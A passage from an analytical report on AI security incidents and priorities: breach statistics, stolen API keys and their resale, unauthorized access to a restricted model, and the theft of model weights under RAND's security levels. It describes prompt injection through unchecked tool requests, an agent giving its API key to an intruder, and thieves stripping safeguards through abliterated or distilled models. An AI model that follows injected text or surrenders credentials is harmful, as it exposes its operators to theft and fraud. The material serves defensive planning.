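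The Fireworks breach was part of a wave that also hit other companies hosting AI models or developer tools. *“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms* (Read and McCarthy, 2026) counts at least nine companies that disclosed incidents in October. Six had given some indication of the cause. Fireworks, Zeabur and Lightning AI blamed access to credentials, Railway blamed a flaw in the servers that build its software, Warp blamed an outside vendor, and OpenCode blamed an old system. None of the six blamed a manipulated model. Most of the investigations were still under way, and Read and McCarthy both work for Wiz, which sells protection against this kind of breach. However, the causes were named by the breached companies themselves, and Zeabur published a full account before announcing that it would shut down because of the incident.

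### Counting breaches and flaws

Individual cases can show how a conventional flaw causes harm, but not what share of AI security problems such flaws account for. Several studies have tried to measure that share.

IBM (2026) publishes an annual report on the cost of data breaches. For the 2026 edition, the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, studied 602 organizations that had suffered breaches between March 2025 and February 2026. More than 20% reported a breach that targeted AI models or applications. The most common causes were compromised APIs, applications or plug-ins, at 27%, and cloud misconfigurations affecting AI workloads, also at 27%. (IBM's headline figure, that one in four malicious breaches were "AI-enabled", is about attackers' tools, such as deepfakes, and has no bearing on flaws in AI products.)

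The two causes can't safely be added to conclude that 54% of AI breaches begin in the surrounding system, because some organizations may have named both. IBM's announcement doesn't state whether they could name more than one cause. It also doesn't make clear what the percentages are based on. If they are shares of the organizations with an AI breach, which is the natural reading, each 27% represents only about 33 organizations, and the margin of error would be about eight percentage points even for a random sample.

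The categories are also broad. An attacker can compromise a plug-in through a missing login check, which is a conventional flaw, or through hidden text that the model follows as instructions, which is not a conventional flaw. IBM describes both as weaknesses in surrounding systems, and it sells software for securing those systems. That doesn't make its figures wrong, but they would be more convincing if an organization with less to gain found the same result.

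In a second study, *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026) collected 295 security advisories published on GitHub between January 2025 and January 2026 that mentioned language models or related tools. Each advisory describes a flaw in an open-source software package and classifies it using a standard catalog of coding errors. The most common error was code injection, with 24 cases, followed by command injection and the unsafe loading of stored data, with 22 each. They found no new class of coding error specific to language models.

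This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because whoever files an advisory has to choose from an existing catalog of weaknesses and has no field for recording that a model was involved. A new kind of weakness would therefore be hard to see. To look further, Shifat and colleagues sampled 100 of the advisories for packages that provide or support language models. They classified each one by hand, using a list of risks published by OWASP, an organization that promotes software security, and could give an advisory more than one label.

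| Risk | Advisories out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Supply chain (compromised or flawed models, data, tools or software packages) | 44 |
| Excessive agency (a model with more power to act than it needs) | 20 |
| Prompt injection | 18 |
| Disclosure of sensitive information | 17 |
| Unbounded consumption (use that exhausts a server or a budget) | 17 |
| Improper output handling (software that uses a model's output unchecked) | 12 |
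| Data and model poisoning | 7 |
| Weaknesses in the search index that finds text for a model | 1 |

The supply-chain figure is high partly because the data came from GitHub's advisories, which mostly concern packages that other developers build into their products. Many of the flaws are therefore supply-chain risks for those developers.

The 18 cases of prompt injection show that the standard labels had hidden the model's role in a substantial minority of flaws, but not that 18% of the effort should go into making models resist prompt injection. Ten of the 18 also involved excessive agency and ten involved improper output handling, with seven involving both. So at least 13 of the attacks also depended on how much the surrounding software allowed or how it treated the model's output. In one typical sequence, a prompt influences the details of a tool request, and the software passes the request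 unchecked to a component that runs commands. Either a robust model or a check on the request could stop this attack.

### When the model is part of the exploit

Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, separated the model's role more strictly by asking whether an attacker could exploit a flaw without the model doing anything. This resembles the replacement test but applies to the whole attack, so the furniture shop's mixed case would count as a flaw that needs the model.

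The team started with 230 open-source components listed by Huntr, a service that pays people for finding flaws in AI software, and gathered 2,888 known vulnerabilities from three public databases. Five security researchers reviewed them by hand. They judged that 2,772 had nothing to do with language models, 75 were in software that uses language models but didn't depend on the model's behavior, and 41 did depend on it.

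In 20 of the 41 flaws, the software ran code or expressions that the model had written. In seven it ran a database query from the model, and in another seven the model chose a tool or filled in the details of an action. The remaining seven involved displaying or processing the model's output. Fifty-one percent of these flaws were rated critical, a higher share than among other flaws in language-model software. The size of the difference is uncertain, because the paper reports 15.5 percentage points in its abstract and 28.8 in its main text.

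The flaws that needed the model were also harder to repair. Across 20 combinations of agent and model, AI coding agents fixed an average of 26% of them, compared with 37% of the 75 flaws that didn't need the model. The developers' own repairs were longer for the flaws that needed the model, with a median of 43 changed lines compared with 14 for the others.

One of these flaws closely resembles the mixed case. LlamaIndex, a tool for connecting models to data, let a model write database queries and ran them directly. An attacker could get the model to write a query with the command ATTACH DATABASE, which creates a file on the server. A repair agent tried to block queries containing dangerous words, but its filter also rejected harmless queries that mentioned something called "attach". The developers instead set the database to refuse the action, however the query was worded.

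By the definitions used here, the developers' fix is system security, because it doesn't depend on judging what the text means. A flaw can therefore be exploitable only through the model and still be best fixed outside it. In a second example, a chatbot displayed HTML from the model that could run an attacker's code in another user's browser. The developers fixed this by sanitizing all HTML just before displaying it.

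To exploit one of these 41 flaws, an attacker usually has to get a harmful output from the model, and the software then has to act on it, so safeguards in either can stop the attack. Model safeguards offer no protection against the other 75. The study's tests replayed fixed harmful outputs instead of trying to get them from a live model, so they show whether the software is safe once the model has failed, but not how much a more robust model would reduce the risk from the 41.

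Flaws that need the model make up 1.4% of the 2,888 vulnerabilities that Ma and colleagues collected, but 35% of the 116 that were in language-model software. People could quote either figure, depending on whether they favor work on servers or on models. The higher figure is more relevant to a company building an AI product, because most of the flaws it excludes had nothing to do with language models. But it doesn't account for how likely each flaw is to cause harm. The records also end in 2025, so they provide little evidence about the more capable agents that companies have connected to their systems since then.

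### What the counts can prove

All of these counts suffer from selection bias, which means that the cases that enter the count differ systematically from those that don't.

An outside researcher can easily find an open database by scanning, take a screenshot as proof and call the owner. Companies that lose personal data often have to notify regulators and customers, as Uber did after its data leaked through Fireworks. A user who gets dangerous help from a jailbroken model has no reason to report it, and the developer may never notice. IBM's study starts from organizations that had a data breach, so it would miss such a case. GitHub's advisories cover packages with patchable versions, which leaves out most weaknesses in models that a company hosts itself.

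Differences in reporting can greatly distort incident counts. Suppose that conventional flaws and model failures each cause 100 incidents in a year. If half of the conventional incidents become public but only one in twenty of the model failures does, a researcher will find 50 conventional incidents and five model failures. Conventional flaws will appear to cause 91% of incidents when they cause half. Nobody knows the true reporting rates, and many exposed databases probably go unnoticed too, so the bias may not be this strong.

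Counts also depend on how an incident is defined. OECD's *DeepSeek AI Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Information* (2025), an entry in an international monitor of AI incidents, counts the open database as an AI incident because it exposed the data of people using an AI app. That is reasonable for tracking harm to users, but the monitor's total is not a count of misbehaving models, since it includes this database, which had no password.

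The number of exposed records is also a poor measure of how much damage people suffered. Of the five cases, only Fireworks involved a confirmed criminal theft. Researchers found the exposed databases of DeepSeek, Chat & Ask AI and Moltbook, and there is no public evidence that criminals found them first. CodeWall's attack on Lilli was a test. An open database is still dangerous, because thieves can just as easily find a flaw that researchers can find in minutes.

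Even a perfect count would not settle where the next unit of effort should go. For each kind of incident, the marginal return is roughly

number of incidents × average damage × fraction that the next unit would prevent.

A count estimates only the number of incidents. Suppose a group of companies has 90 incidents a year from conventional flaws, costing $10,000 each, and 10 through the model, costing $200,000 each. The next unit of effort could prevent 10% of the conventional incidents, saving $90,000, or 5% of the model incidents, saving $100,000. Work on the model would save slightly more, although conventional flaws cause nine incidents out of ten. But if most of the 90 came from open databases, and one unit of effort could prevent half of the 90, it would save $450,000.

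Past spending can also distort the share of incidents caused by model failures. If companies have already invested heavily in model safeguards, model failures may be rare because the investment worked, and cutting it would make them more common. A small share therefore doesn't show that the earlier spending was wasted or that more would be worthwhile.

The evidence on repairs is therefore more useful than the shares. Codeway and Moltbook each closed their databases within hours of a warning. When Shifat and colleagues collected the GitHub advisories, maintainers had fixed about four-fifths of the flaws in them. So for many conventional flaws, a little effort prevents much of the harm, as long as somebody looks for them.

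A survey that reports how many products it checked can also help an owner decide whether to look for a flaw. After finding the Chat & Ask AI leak, the researcher scanned 200 iPhone apps for the same mistake and found it in 103 of them, according to Hackread. The apps may not have been typical, and this rate may not apply to the furniture shop. But suppose the shop has only a 5% chance of such a flaw, the flaw would cost it $20,000 on average, and a check costs $200. The check is then worth $1,000, or five times its price. Once the shop has run the check and fixed what it found, the chance of a remaining flaw might be 0.5%. Repeating the check would then be worth only $100, so the shop should spend the next $200 on something else.

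## Stolen access: what a thief can do with a key

Many of the attackers of October 2026 were looking for API keys as well as stored data. Unlike a stolen chat transcript, a stolen key can be canceled, so its owner can still limit the harm after the theft. The possible harm depends on which model the key gives access to and which of that model's safeguards still apply to the thief.

### Grading stolen access

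METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models for developers and governments, has published the categories into which it sorts its data and credentials:

- **Category 1, published:** anything METR shows to the public.
- **Category 2, generic model access:** unpublished results and outputs from public models, and API keys to those models.
- **Category 3, sensitive model access:** results and outputs from private models, and keys to private models, to models without their usual safeguards, or to hidden chains of thought (the written reasoning that developers don't show to customers).
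- **Category 4, highly sensitive information:** for example, how a developer trains its models or when it plans to release them.

According to a footnote, a key to a public model stays in category 2 if the developer has merely agreed not to store the conversations. It moves to category 3 if the developer has switched off the safeguards or a government restricts access to the model.

Category 3 puts restricted models together with models whose safeguards are reduced. These need separating here, because different protections survive the theft.

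| What the key opens | Safety training and the developer's classifiers | Identity checks and bans | What the thief gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| A public model | Still work | Fall on the key's owner | Free use in someone else's name |
| A restricted model | Work if the developer kept them on | Already beaten | Abilities that few people have |
| A model with reduced safeguards | Weak or absent | Fall on the key's owner | Dangerous help without a jailbreak |

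(A thief with stolen weights is free of all these protections.)

Suppose a thief uses a furniture shop's key to ask for help making a poison. The developer's classifier blocks the requests, and after five of them the developer closes the account. But the account belongs to the shop, so the shop loses its assistant and the thief moves on to another key.

Stolen keys also weaken the model's own safeguards. If each attempt has a 1% chance of getting past them, someone with one account and five attempts succeeds 5% of the time. A thief with 100 stolen keys has 500 attempts and succeeds 99% of the time. Making the model ten times harder to fool would lower that to 39%, and so would leaving the thief with only ten keys. Doing both would lower it to 5%. The example assumes that attempts succeed independently, but it shows that key security and model robustness can be two ways to reduce the same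 risk.

### Three weeks on METR's account

METR lost a category 2 key in March 2026. One of its researchers was running agents on a personal cloud machine, through a web app that was supposed to require a Google login. The app was "vibe-coded" (mostly written by an AI), and a bug silently disabled the login check. For several days, anyone on the internet could use the agents. METR suspects the attacker found the app by searching lists of new websites for names that suggested AI.

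The attacker asked an agent for its API key, added a separate way back into the machine, and used the key for three weeks. The attacker consumed about $600,000 worth of credits, which the model's developer had given to METR for free.

METR gives three reasons for not noticing. Its evaluations normally use a lot of computing and produce many odd error messages, so staff had learned to ignore both. Its usage dashboard didn't show everyone the requests the developer had rejected for exceeding the rate limit. And because METR wasn't paying, it didn't receive a bill or run out of budget. The developer offered no way to set a spending limit on this sort of key.

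Since METR couldn't cap spending on the key, an alert on unusual use would have been the easiest way to limit the loss. If the thief spent at an even rate, about $29,000 of credits a day, canceling the key after one day would have prevented 95% of the loss. Replacing the key every day would have helped less, because the thief could have returned to the machine and copied each new one. METR has since added spending alerts where it can and tightened its rules about putting credentials on outside machines.

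An agent handed over the key, so a more robust model might have made the theft harder. But the attacker was typing where the researcher normally typed, and the model had no reliable way to tell the two apart. Even if the agent had kept the key secret, the attacker could have used the agent on METR's account as long as the app stayed open.

The theft could have been much worse if the researcher had held a category 3 key. In an earlier description of its security, METR (2026) explains that only the researchers evaluating a private model can use it or see its outputs, and that an internal server checks their authorization on every request. This separation kept the thief away from unreleased models, though it did not reduce the $600,000.

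METR's grading of access by sensitivity nearly failed in May, while attackers were systematically probing its systems. METR had accidentally exposed a database query tool on its public website, and a bug in the tool could have given outsiders access to unpublished results. The database was supposed to hold only category 2 data, but some more sensitive category 3 outputs had ended up there by mistake. An independent researcher reported the bug, and METR found no sign that the attackers had discovered it. Graded access protects sensitive material only if someone checks that each item is stored at the right level.

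### The market for stolen access

A thief who has no use for a stolen key can sell it. Google's researchers call the theft of model access "LLMjacking" and report that some criminals break in while others run "LLM Mixers", services that pool stolen keys and resell the access. *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (Markovic, 2026) describes one called Jet Night, which charges about $60 a month for a plan that would cost $100 to $250 from a legitimate seller. One of its suppliers used a victim's access to make more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours, running up nearly $1 million in charges. That sum would buy about 16,000 monthly subscriptions to Jet Night, so the victims probably lose far more than the resellers earn.

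A company can be a victim even if it doesn't use AI. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) reports that thieves with stolen cloud logins have switched on AI services that the owner had never activated.

Read and McCarthy followed two companies' keys after thieves took them from a breached vendor. Within 30 minutes of the reported theft, somebody had tested both keys with a request to Claude Fable 5.1, which failed, and then one to the older Opus 5.5, which worked. For days afterward, the thieves made only 14 to 120 calls a day with each key, apparently to check that it was still valid. Heavy use of one key began on the fourth day, with about 800,000 calls in 30 hours, and ended when somebody dealt with the key.

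If that key had been valid for only a day, it would have expired well before the heavy use began. A rule that accepted it only from the vendor's own servers would have blocked even the first test, which came from a home internet address. Thieves would use short-lived keys at once, but a reseller who promises a month of access would need a constant supply of new ones. Jet Night has already announced several outages, probably because victims canceled their keys.

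A spending cap limits the loss even if nobody notices the theft. Tech Newsday's *API key breach triggers $82K Gemini bill for developer team* describes a small team whose bill went from $180 a month to $82,000 in 48 hours. At that rate, a cap of $1,800, ten times the normal bill, would have stopped the thief after about an hour. But a thief who reaches the cap also shuts down the owner's product. The furniture shop can easily accept a day without its assistant to avoid an $82,000 bill, while a business that depends on its model might prefer an alert and someone on call to answer it.

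A more robust model would have done little to prevent these bills, because writing code is an acceptable request and the model has no information about who is paying.

These figures come largely from companies that sell security. Google owns both Mandiant, which handled many of the cases behind Google's findings, and Wiz, where Read and McCarthy work, so the two sources don't independently confirm each other. But METR, which has no security product to sell, describes much the same pattern.

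### Losing many keys at once

The resale market makes it worthwhile to attack companies that hold other people's keys. In May 2026, a mistake by the company behind LiteLLM, an open-source tool that many AI developers use, gave attackers a way to reach those developers. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that the company accidentally published a file containing the master key to an internal tool for running agents. The company noticed and took the file down, but never canceled the key.

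In October an attacker used the key to get into the tool, where they found a token that controlled all of LiteLLM's code repositories. They then released a version of LiteLLM that stole its users' credentials. In the roughly two hours it was available, people or automated systems downloaded it about 49,000 times. Within four and a half hours of the release, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud logins to see which AI models the logins could reach. No affected organization has publicly confirmed a breach, and one user may account for many downloads, so the number of victims is unknown.

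Canceling the key in May would have closed this route within minutes. Taking the file down protected the key only from people who hadn't yet copied it. Automatic expiry after 90 days would also have worked, because even a key issued on May 31 would have expired in August. According to LiteLLM's published account, the attacker didn't need to fool a model at any step, so money spent on model robustness would not have helped here.

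Railway, a cloud hosting company, is a harder case because its attacker began with a flaw nobody knew about. Railway prepared several customers' software on the same machine, in compartments meant to be isolated from each other. According to *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026), an attacker partly escaped from one compartment on October 20 and found a credential that Railway's servers used to prepare the software. An internal scheduling system should have rejected the credential but accepted it, which helped the attacker obtain a copy of Railway's own code.

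An alert reached an engineer six and a half hours after the escape, and Railway replaced the credential three and a half hours later. By then the attacker could search the code for other ways in. TechRadar's *Cloud hosting firm Railway says recent breach leads to $740,000* reports that the attacker then found a badly configured login mechanism, used it to get temporary cloud credentials, and used those to reach a database of customers' encrypted secrets and the information needed to decrypt them. The attack lasted about 26 hours, exposed secrets from at most 100,000 customer workspaces (1.85% of the total), and led to about $740,000 in fraudulent AI charges. Railway has promised to cover whatever the AI providers won't refund.

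Even without knowing about the flaw, Railway could have limited what it exposed. The cheapest measure was probably to make the scheduling system reject credentials not meant for it. Giving each customer a separate machine would have been stronger protection, but it would have added a cost for every customer. Short-lived credentials alone would not have been enough, because the temporary ones lasted long enough for an attacker this fast to use them.

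Ten days later, attackers breached Northflank, another hosting company. According to the company's timeline, given in Bot Mutiny's *Northflank Tells Customers to Rotate All Secrets After Breach* (2026), an engineer reviewed the first alert within a minute and applied a first fix within twenty. Northflank told customers to "assume all environment variables have been decrypted", which meant treating every secret they had stored there as stolen. Several customers confirmed that strangers had used their AI keys, according to KIberblick's *Northflank* (2026). At the start of November, Northflank still hadn't explained how the attackers got in or how many customers they had affected, so it is too early to say what would have stopped them.

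Customers could have limited their losses with a spending cap and a key restricted to the models their product needs. These take perhaps an hour to set up, and they work whichever vendor loses the key. A warning from the vendor will often come too late to prevent the first misuse. Northflank went public about two hours after the alert, which is fast, but the thieves that Read and McCarthy tracked had tested their keys within 30 minutes. More robust models would not have made the keys stolen at Railway and Northflank any less useful for ordinary paid work.

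### Does a stolen key to a public model add danger?

Fraudulent bills are a real loss, but they are very different from the harms that model-level safeguards mainly exist to prevent. A stolen key adds danger only to the extent that it lets the thief do more harm than they could have done without it. For a single request to a public model, that added danger is close to zero, because anyone can open an account and face the same safeguards as the thief.

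The Railway attack supports this objection. Cooper and colleagues, citing Wiz, report that the attackers used "abliterated" models, which are open models altered to remove their refusals. Before they stole any keys, the attackers already had an AI that would help them hack.

The objection is weaker for large numbers of requests. With a hundred stolen keys, a thief can make many more jailbreak attempts and keep going after losing some of the accounts, as in the earlier example. The thief can also run work on a scale that few criminals could afford, because the keys' owners are billed for it. John Hultquist of Google's threat intelligence group argues in Sugue's article that securing these accounts protects other people from "a deluge of cheap, autonomous attacks". But attackers also run their tools on cheap open models, as the NCSC found, so cutting off stolen access would push some of them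 onto weaker models without stopping them.

Railway's investigators believe that the thieves wanted to sell the keys for distillation, which means training a smaller model to imitate a larger one by using many of its answers. If so, the harm could continue after the keys stop working. Whoever trains the copy can leave every refusal out of its training data. The original model's safeguards would still limit the dangerous material that the copy could learn from it directly, but general skills such as coding would carry over.

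Nobody seems to have measured how much harm stolen access has caused to third parties. This hardly matters to the furniture shop, because the possible bill alone justifies an hour spent setting caps. It matters more to an AI developer deciding how much to spend on detecting stolen keys among its customers, because without an estimate of that harm, the developer might treat the whole problem as a billing dispute.

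### When access control is the safeguard

With a restricted model, a thief can't get the same help elsewhere, so nearly all the harm counts as added danger.

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, but withheld it from general release because of its skill at hacking. In testing, the model found thousands of unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers, and wrote working attacks for some of them. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* reports that Anthropic gave about fifty organizations access to give them a head start on defense.

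Refusals are of limited use for a model with this purpose. An engineer who wants to repair a browser and a criminal who wants to attack it can send the same request, and the engineer needs a full answer. The only difference is who is asking, which logins and permissions have to establish. Anthropic chose the model's users, so access control does much of what safety training would do in a public model. A weakness in a vendor's login system is therefore a weakness in the main safeguard against misuse.

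On April 21, Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported such a weakness. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorized access "through one of our third-party vendor environments" and had no evidence that the access affected its core systems or extended beyond that vendor's environment.

Everything else comes from the press, mostly from one unnamed person who showed Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. By this account, a handful of people in a private online forum gained access to the model on the day it was announced and had used it regularly since, though not for hacking. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, adds that one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, and that the group guessed the model's location from details leaked in an earlier breach of Mercor, an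 AI training startup. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* reports that they used the contractor's credentials. Daring Fireball's *Unauthorized Users in Discord Group Had Weekslong Access* (2026) quotes a report by The Verge that the group had also reached other unreleased Anthropic models. The live demonstration is good evidence that the group had access, but the claim that the group did nothing harmful rests on the source's word.

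If the press accounts are right, the easiest remedy was to check, on every request, that the account was allowed to use the model, as METR does for private models. Guessing the location would then not have given access unless the contractor's account was already entitled to use Mythos, in which case too many accounts were entitled. Better resistance to jailbreaks would not have prevented the reported uses, because they needed no jailbreak.

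David Lindner, the security chief of the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access, and that a leak "was bound to happen". Hypothetically, if 3,000 people have access and each has a one in a thousand chance of letting an outsider in during the year, the chance of at least one leak is 95%. Halving each person's chance through better login security would lower it only to 78%. Limiting access to 300 people instead would lower it to 26%.

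If a model-level safeguard halved the harm an intruder does, then with 3,000 users it would reduce expected harm as much as lowering the chance of a leak from 95% to 48%. That would help more than the improved logins but less than the shorter list. So a developer that insists on a long list has more reason to work on the model, even though some of the new refusals would obstruct the defenders it wants to help.

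The developer can also try to catch intruders sooner. The Mythos group reportedly had access for two weeks, and a system that spotted unfamiliar users within a day would have cut that by 93%. Anthropic could end the access once it knew, which it could not have done if the weights had been stolen. But even a day of access to a model like Mythos may be too long. According to The Next Web, Anthropic engineers with no security training asked Mythos to look for serious flaws overnight and had complete, working attacks by morning.

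## Stolen weights: when every safeguard is lost at once

Unlike the group that reached Mythos, a thief who has a model's weights needs nothing more from the developer.

A hosted model's classifiers run on the developer's servers, monitoring relies on logs from those servers, and a ban closes an account there. A stolen copy running on the thief's machines bypasses all three protections. Safety training stays in the stolen weights, but the thief can undo it with more training. The *Frontier Safety Framework*, Google's policy on severe AI risks, therefore treats the release of weights as a possible loss of every safeguard "trained into or deployed with the model".

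Running a stolen model is also far cheaper than building one. RAND, a nonprofit research organization, estimated in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that a thief would pay less than half a cent per thousand tokens to run the model. The report cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The thief would also need the model's architecture (its structure before training), but developers find that harder to keep secret than the weights.

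### Does weight security come first?

The case for securing the weights before anything else has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Safeguards bind only people who use the model through the developer's service.
2. Theft puts the model outside that service for good.
3. Somebody who is able to steal the weights exists and wants them.
4. So the value of the safeguards is capped by the chance that the weights stay secret.

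As a formula, the expected value of the safeguards is

value if the weights stay secret × probability of no theft.

Suppose people would do 100 units of harm with a model that had no safeguards, and that the safeguards prevent 80% of this harm while the weights are secret but none of it if they are stolen. If the chance of theft is 5%, the safeguards prevent 76 units on average. If it is 40%, they prevent 48.

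| | No theft: 0.95 | No theft: 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm prevented now | 76 | 48 |
| Gain if safeguards prevent 90% instead of 80% | 9.5 | 6 |
| Gain from perfect safeguards | 19 | 12 |
| Gain from perfect weight security | 4 | 32 |

The developer in the right-hand column should probably work on its weight security. The one in the left-hand column has little left to gain there and should improve its safeguards. As with alternative routes, if raising either protection by a percentage point takes the same effort, the developer should raise whichever is lower. Theft does cap the value of safeguards, but that doesn't mean weight security always comes first.

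The second premise is also too strong. After a theft, the developer still hosts its own copy, and most people who would misuse the model still have to use that copy unless the thief publishes the weights. A government that steals a model for its own use has good reason to keep it private. If a theft removes only a quarter of the safeguards' value, and the probability of no theft is 0.6, the safeguards still prevent 72 units rather than 48.

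Theft can also cause harm that hosted safeguards were never meant to prevent. For example, a rival government could use a stolen model to build stronger ones. This would be a reason to protect the weights even if the model had no safeguards.

### RAND's five security levels

The third premise depends on who the thief is. RAND interviewed 32 experts, listed 38 ways to steal weights, and estimated which kinds of attacker could use each one. It then placed each defense at the lowest security level (SL) whose attackers could use the method it blocks. Each level also includes the defenses from the levels below it.

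| Level | Attackers it is meant to stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, access controls |
| SL2 | Most professionals making opportunistic attacks of moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, logs of all sensitive access |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, terrorist groups and insiders | Access only through software that makes copying hard; two independent layers of security |
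| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a fully isolated network except in production; eight independent layers |

RAND's wording gets more cautious toward the highest security level. It says an SL4 system "can likely thwart" its attackers, but only that one "could plausibly" claim an SL5 system thwarts its attackers.

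The limit on outgoing data works because the weights of frontier models take up terabytes. A thief could copy one terabyte in about 17 minutes at a gigabyte per second, but would need 116 days at 100 kilobytes per second. Some of the experts considered such limits extremely useful and nearly free of side effects, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes another way to slow covert theft, by checking the model's operation, with the goal of making it take days or years instead of minutes or hours.

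Many of the 38 methods are alternative routes to the weights, so defenses against one don't block the others. RAND warns that an attacker can get around an otherwise thorough defense by stealing a forgotten, less secure copy, and that defenses against hackers don't make up for a gap in protection against bribery or break-ins. Moving stray copies onto a few monitored systems is therefore one of the best early steps. According to *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, researchers at some developers still keep weights on their laptops.

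RAND's list also includes a few model-level safeguards. SL2 calls for adversarial training and SL3 for detection of hostile inputs, because some attacks on the weights start with a prompt that makes the surrounding software run code.

### What the developers promise

Leading developers publish security goals, but these don't reveal how likely a theft is.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) borrows RAND's levels as goals without adopting the specific measures. For models that could greatly help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or large-scale manipulation, it recommends "Security Level 2+", which is SL2 with extra measures against insiders and well-funded criminals. It recommends SL3 for models that substantially accelerate AI research, and SL4 for models that can fully automate the work of any team of AI researchers at Google. It recommends these levels as minimums for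 the whole industry. Google says its own security may often exceed them, but doesn't say by how much.

Google stops at 2+ for biological and chemical weapons, reasoning that the people such a model would help most are unlikely to be skilled thieves. This argument is weaker than it looks because the thief and the user can be different people. A criminal group could steal the weights and post them online for anyone to use.

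Anthropic uses its own scale. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how the company introduced its "ASL-3" standard, which covers both misuse and weight theft, with Claude Opus 4. In the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic promises to maintain or improve those protections. For models that could replace scarce experts in designing new biological or chemical weapons, or fully automate AI research, the company thinks safety would probably require roughly RAND's SL4. It recommends this level to the industry but declines to commit to it alone. Its own plan is to fund "moonshot" research on security against the best-resourced attackers, and it had launched this research by April 2026.

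GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the older policy committed Anthropic to pausing if it couldn't put the required protections in place in time. Anthropic has retreated from that promise and now argues that some commitments make sense only if competitors match them.

One developer can do little alone to prevent the theft of models that others can also build. Suppose five developers have equally capable models, and each has a 0.95 chance of keeping its weights for a year. The chance that nobody loses them is 0.77. If one developer raises its own chance to 0.99, the chance that nobody loses them rises only to 0.81, but if all five do so, it rises to 0.95. However, making security depend on competitors can keep it low everywhere. Google's framework allows it to accept a lower level of security if that matches what others apply to similar models. If every developer followed this rule,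 they could all settle at a low level, like the groups in the weakest-link experiments.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some developers commit to protecting weights from crime syndicates and insiders, which is RAND's definition of SL3, while others have made no public commitment. A commitment doesn't show that a developer has achieved this protection. The speaker in the FAR.AI talk could give only a personal estimate of developers' actual security level, which is "not publicly stated anywhere".

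RAND expects SL4 to require much larger sacrifices of productivity and convenience than SL3, and possibly changes to how companies build data centers. Some of its experts insisted that at most a few dozen people should have access to the weights, while others found this unnecessary or impractical. In 2024 RAND judged SL5 "currently not possible" and thought that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies.

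*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) now lists 43 controls and has a target date of 2028 or 2029. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national program to reach SL5. The standard starts with buildings, hardware and staff, because companies have to plan those years ahead. A developer that will need SL5 in 2029 therefore can't wait until the danger is obvious, even if classifiers are the better purchase this year.

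The 2026 research agenda by Gekker and colleagues ranks confidential computing, which uses special hardware to protect weights while the model runs, fourth for importance. A tamper-proof hardware module for storing weights ranks eighth. Neither is among the ten most cost-effective projects, and the agenda calls for public investment in protections that a single company can't justify commercially. So for one developer acting alone, the best next step is more likely to be finishing SL3 than starting on SL5.

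### Has anyone stolen frontier weights?

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, no confirmed, public case of weight theft was known as of December 2025, and none seems to have come to light since. However, RAND counts one leak, and arguably two, in which a developer permanently lost control of the weights of one of the best models of the time. It cites a Meta language model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024.

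The lack of known thefts is only weak evidence that none has happened. Stealing weights means copying them, so the developer still has its own copy and nothing is visibly missing. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said the great majority of top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 30% chance that somebody has stolen frontier weights, and a 20% chance that such a theft would become known. Hearing of none should lower the 30% estimate only to about 26%.

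The evidence that capable thieves are interested is better. The AI experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted consistently reported that foreign states were targeting American AI. This supports the third premise on motive, but the thieves' chance of success is much less certain. RAND's experts ranged from those who thought the SL3 measures would stop everyone to those who thought no defense would seriously hinder a top state's best operation. The more expensive levels, SL4 and SL5, are worth buying only if the truth lies in between. They would waste money if the first group is right, and may also do so, at least against those states, if the second is.

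### What a few months of secrecy is worth

Anyone can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards, just as a thief could with a stolen model. The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by an estimated three months to a year or so, depending on the skill. Researchers cited in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* think that China's embrace of open-weight models is narrowing its gap with the United States. Once an open model catches up, a stolen copy of the older closed model gives its holder little that is new, so weight security delays access to a model's capabilities until open models match them.

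For a rough estimate, suppose that a stolen model would cause $10 million of extra harm a month until an equally capable open model appears, and that any theft would happen on the day of release. Suppose also that better security would reduce the probability of theft from 0.4 to 0.05.

| Lag of open models | Harm from a theft at release | Value of the better security | Harm if the theft comes four months later |
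|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | $30 million | $10.5 million | None |
| 6 months | $60 million | $21 million | $20 million |
| 12 months | $120 million | $42 million | $80 million |

If the better security costs $20 million, it is not worth the money when the lag is three months, roughly breaks even at six, and is well worth it at twelve. The last column shows why slowing a thief down can be enough. The limit that made copying a terabyte take 116 days would use up all of a three-month lead, but less than a third of a twelve-month one.

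These figures probably understate the value of security. An intruder who stays hidden can copy each new model as it comes out, so the lead never runs out. Harm may also build up unevenly. If a model can find flaws in every major browser, the first months after its release matter most, because many of the flaws will later have patches. The lag may also be longer on a particular dangerous skill than on general tests.

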